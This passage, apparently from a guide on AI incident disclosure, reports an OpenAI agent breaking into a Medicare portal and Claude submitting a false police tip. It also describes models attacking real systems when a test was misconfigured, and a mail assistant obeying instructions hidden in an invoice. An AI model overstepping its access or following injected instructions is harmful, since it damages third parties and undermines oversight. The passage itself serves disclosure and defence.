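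The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. It called the problem a "security vulnerability", a common subject for messages to such an address, and said that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. A hurried reader could mistake this for an ordinary bug report, although the email later explained that the agent had read internal files and created a new one. A clearer first line would have said that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal on 19 June.

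Otherwise, the email was fairly informative. It described how the agent got in and what it did, and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. OpenAI also offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. Services Australia's own security team confirmed the weakness five days after the email, so the agency didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account for everything.

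Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to the public. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Outsiders can now check the dates mainly because a senator asked for the documents, which the government released in November.

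The breach involved an internal OpenAI agent, so it is only weak evidence about how ChatGPT behaves, and people who use ChatGPT at work should not conclude that an attacker controls it. The breach is stronger evidence about how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company discovered and disclosed two further "critical" incidents only months after they happened. OpenAI has introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Customers could judge that process by whether OpenAI starts discovering incidents sooner after they happen.

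#### The false police tip

Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in the site's form to say it might have information about a case. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

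Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

The police could confirm from their own records that the tip had arrived, but they depended on Anthropic to find out why the model sent it and whether it had sent others elsewhere. Outside checks of an AI company's account are often limited in this way, because the victim has evidence only of what reached its own system and the company holds the rest.

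Companies can release some of that evidence. In another set of incidents, Anthropic's models attacked real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company found four models that had reached the internet and that it notified everyone affected. Anthropic also published a transcript of one incident. With a transcript, outside researchers can question the company's interpretation of what a model did, but they still can't tell whether the company's search missed any incidents.

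### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from 1 January 2027. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers.

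These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they do little about slow detection. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and none of those days would have counted towards a deadline. California's 15-day deadline would then have expired on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the breach may not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

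Neither reporting rule requires the developer to tell affected users. Separate data-breach laws in both states require companies to notify people when an intruder obtains certain kinds of personal information about them. If a hijacked assistant leaks a supplier's prices or gives an employee slanted summaries for two weeks, these laws may not require anyone to tell the people affected. An operator that wants to hear about such incidents should use its contract to require the developer to notify it by a set deadline.

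### Deciding whether to resume

To help people decide whether to use a system again, a notice has to cover the cause, the period, the affected outputs, the fix and an independent check.

Knowing the cause helps the user judge which parts of the system to distrust and what kind of repair to expect. The notice should also include whether an attacker was involved. After an intrusion, someone has to shut the intruder out, whereas misbehaviour without an attacker, like the false police tip, has to be fixed by changing the model, its permissions or the way people supervise it.

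Users need to know the period of the compromise and which outputs were affected so they can decide which past work to check. If the desk doesn't know when the compromise began, it should give the last time it knows the system was sound. A list of the affected messages is much more helpful to someone with 200 summaries on file than a notice that "some responses may have been affected." The operator should keep copies of those messages even if it removes them from view.

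The description of the fix should include what it does not cover. Deleting a poisoned invoice stops that invoice, but the assistant may still obey the next one. Someone outside the team that made the repair should check it, and the notice should list what they tested, because a pass is evidence only about what was tested, as with the signature checks on a model's files.

For the mail assistant, such a notice might read:

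> **The mail assistant's summaries are back, but outside mail is still off.** On Tuesday at 9:00, the assistant began following instructions hidden in an invoice from Hartwell Supplies. The mail server stopped its messages at 9:04. We found no changes to the assistant's software. One summary and three replies were affected, and they are listed in the company portal. The 14 contracts did not leave the company. We deleted the invoice and the notes the assistant had saved from it, and the mail server now holds every attachment to a new address until you approve it. A tester from outside our team sent the assistant 40 emails with similar hidden text, and it followed none of them, but hidden text in another email could still mislead it. You can see its sent mail in the server log. We will test outside mail on Friday and write to you that afternoon.

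The employee should not treat the 40 passes as proof that the assistant is secure. If each email were an independent trial, the result would still be consistent with attackers succeeding up to about 7% of the time. An attacker who keeps adjusting the wording may do better than the tester did. The server's hold on attachments matters more than the test because it limits the damage when the assistant fails.

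She can then decide separately whether to resume each of the assistant's functions. Under the earlier rule for stopping, she compares the harm from resuming a function if the repair failed with the harm from leaving it off if the repair worked. With a 20% chance that the repair failed, as after ten quiet days in the earlier example, leaving the function off is better if the first harm is more than about four times the second. With a 4% chance, as after a good test, the first harm would have to be more than about 23 times the second. Sorting newsletters could resume in either case. Sending contracts to new addresses might be too risky even at 4%, but it could resume if she approved each one, since a failed repair would then do less harm.

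A freelancer without a security team has to do more of this herself. She can check the sent folder and forwarding rules at her mail provider, and change the assistant's password and permissions. She probably can't test the assistant properly, so she depends on the developer's notice. If the notice leaves out the cause or offers no outside check, she can still have the assistant summarise mail that she can check herself, but not let it send anything.
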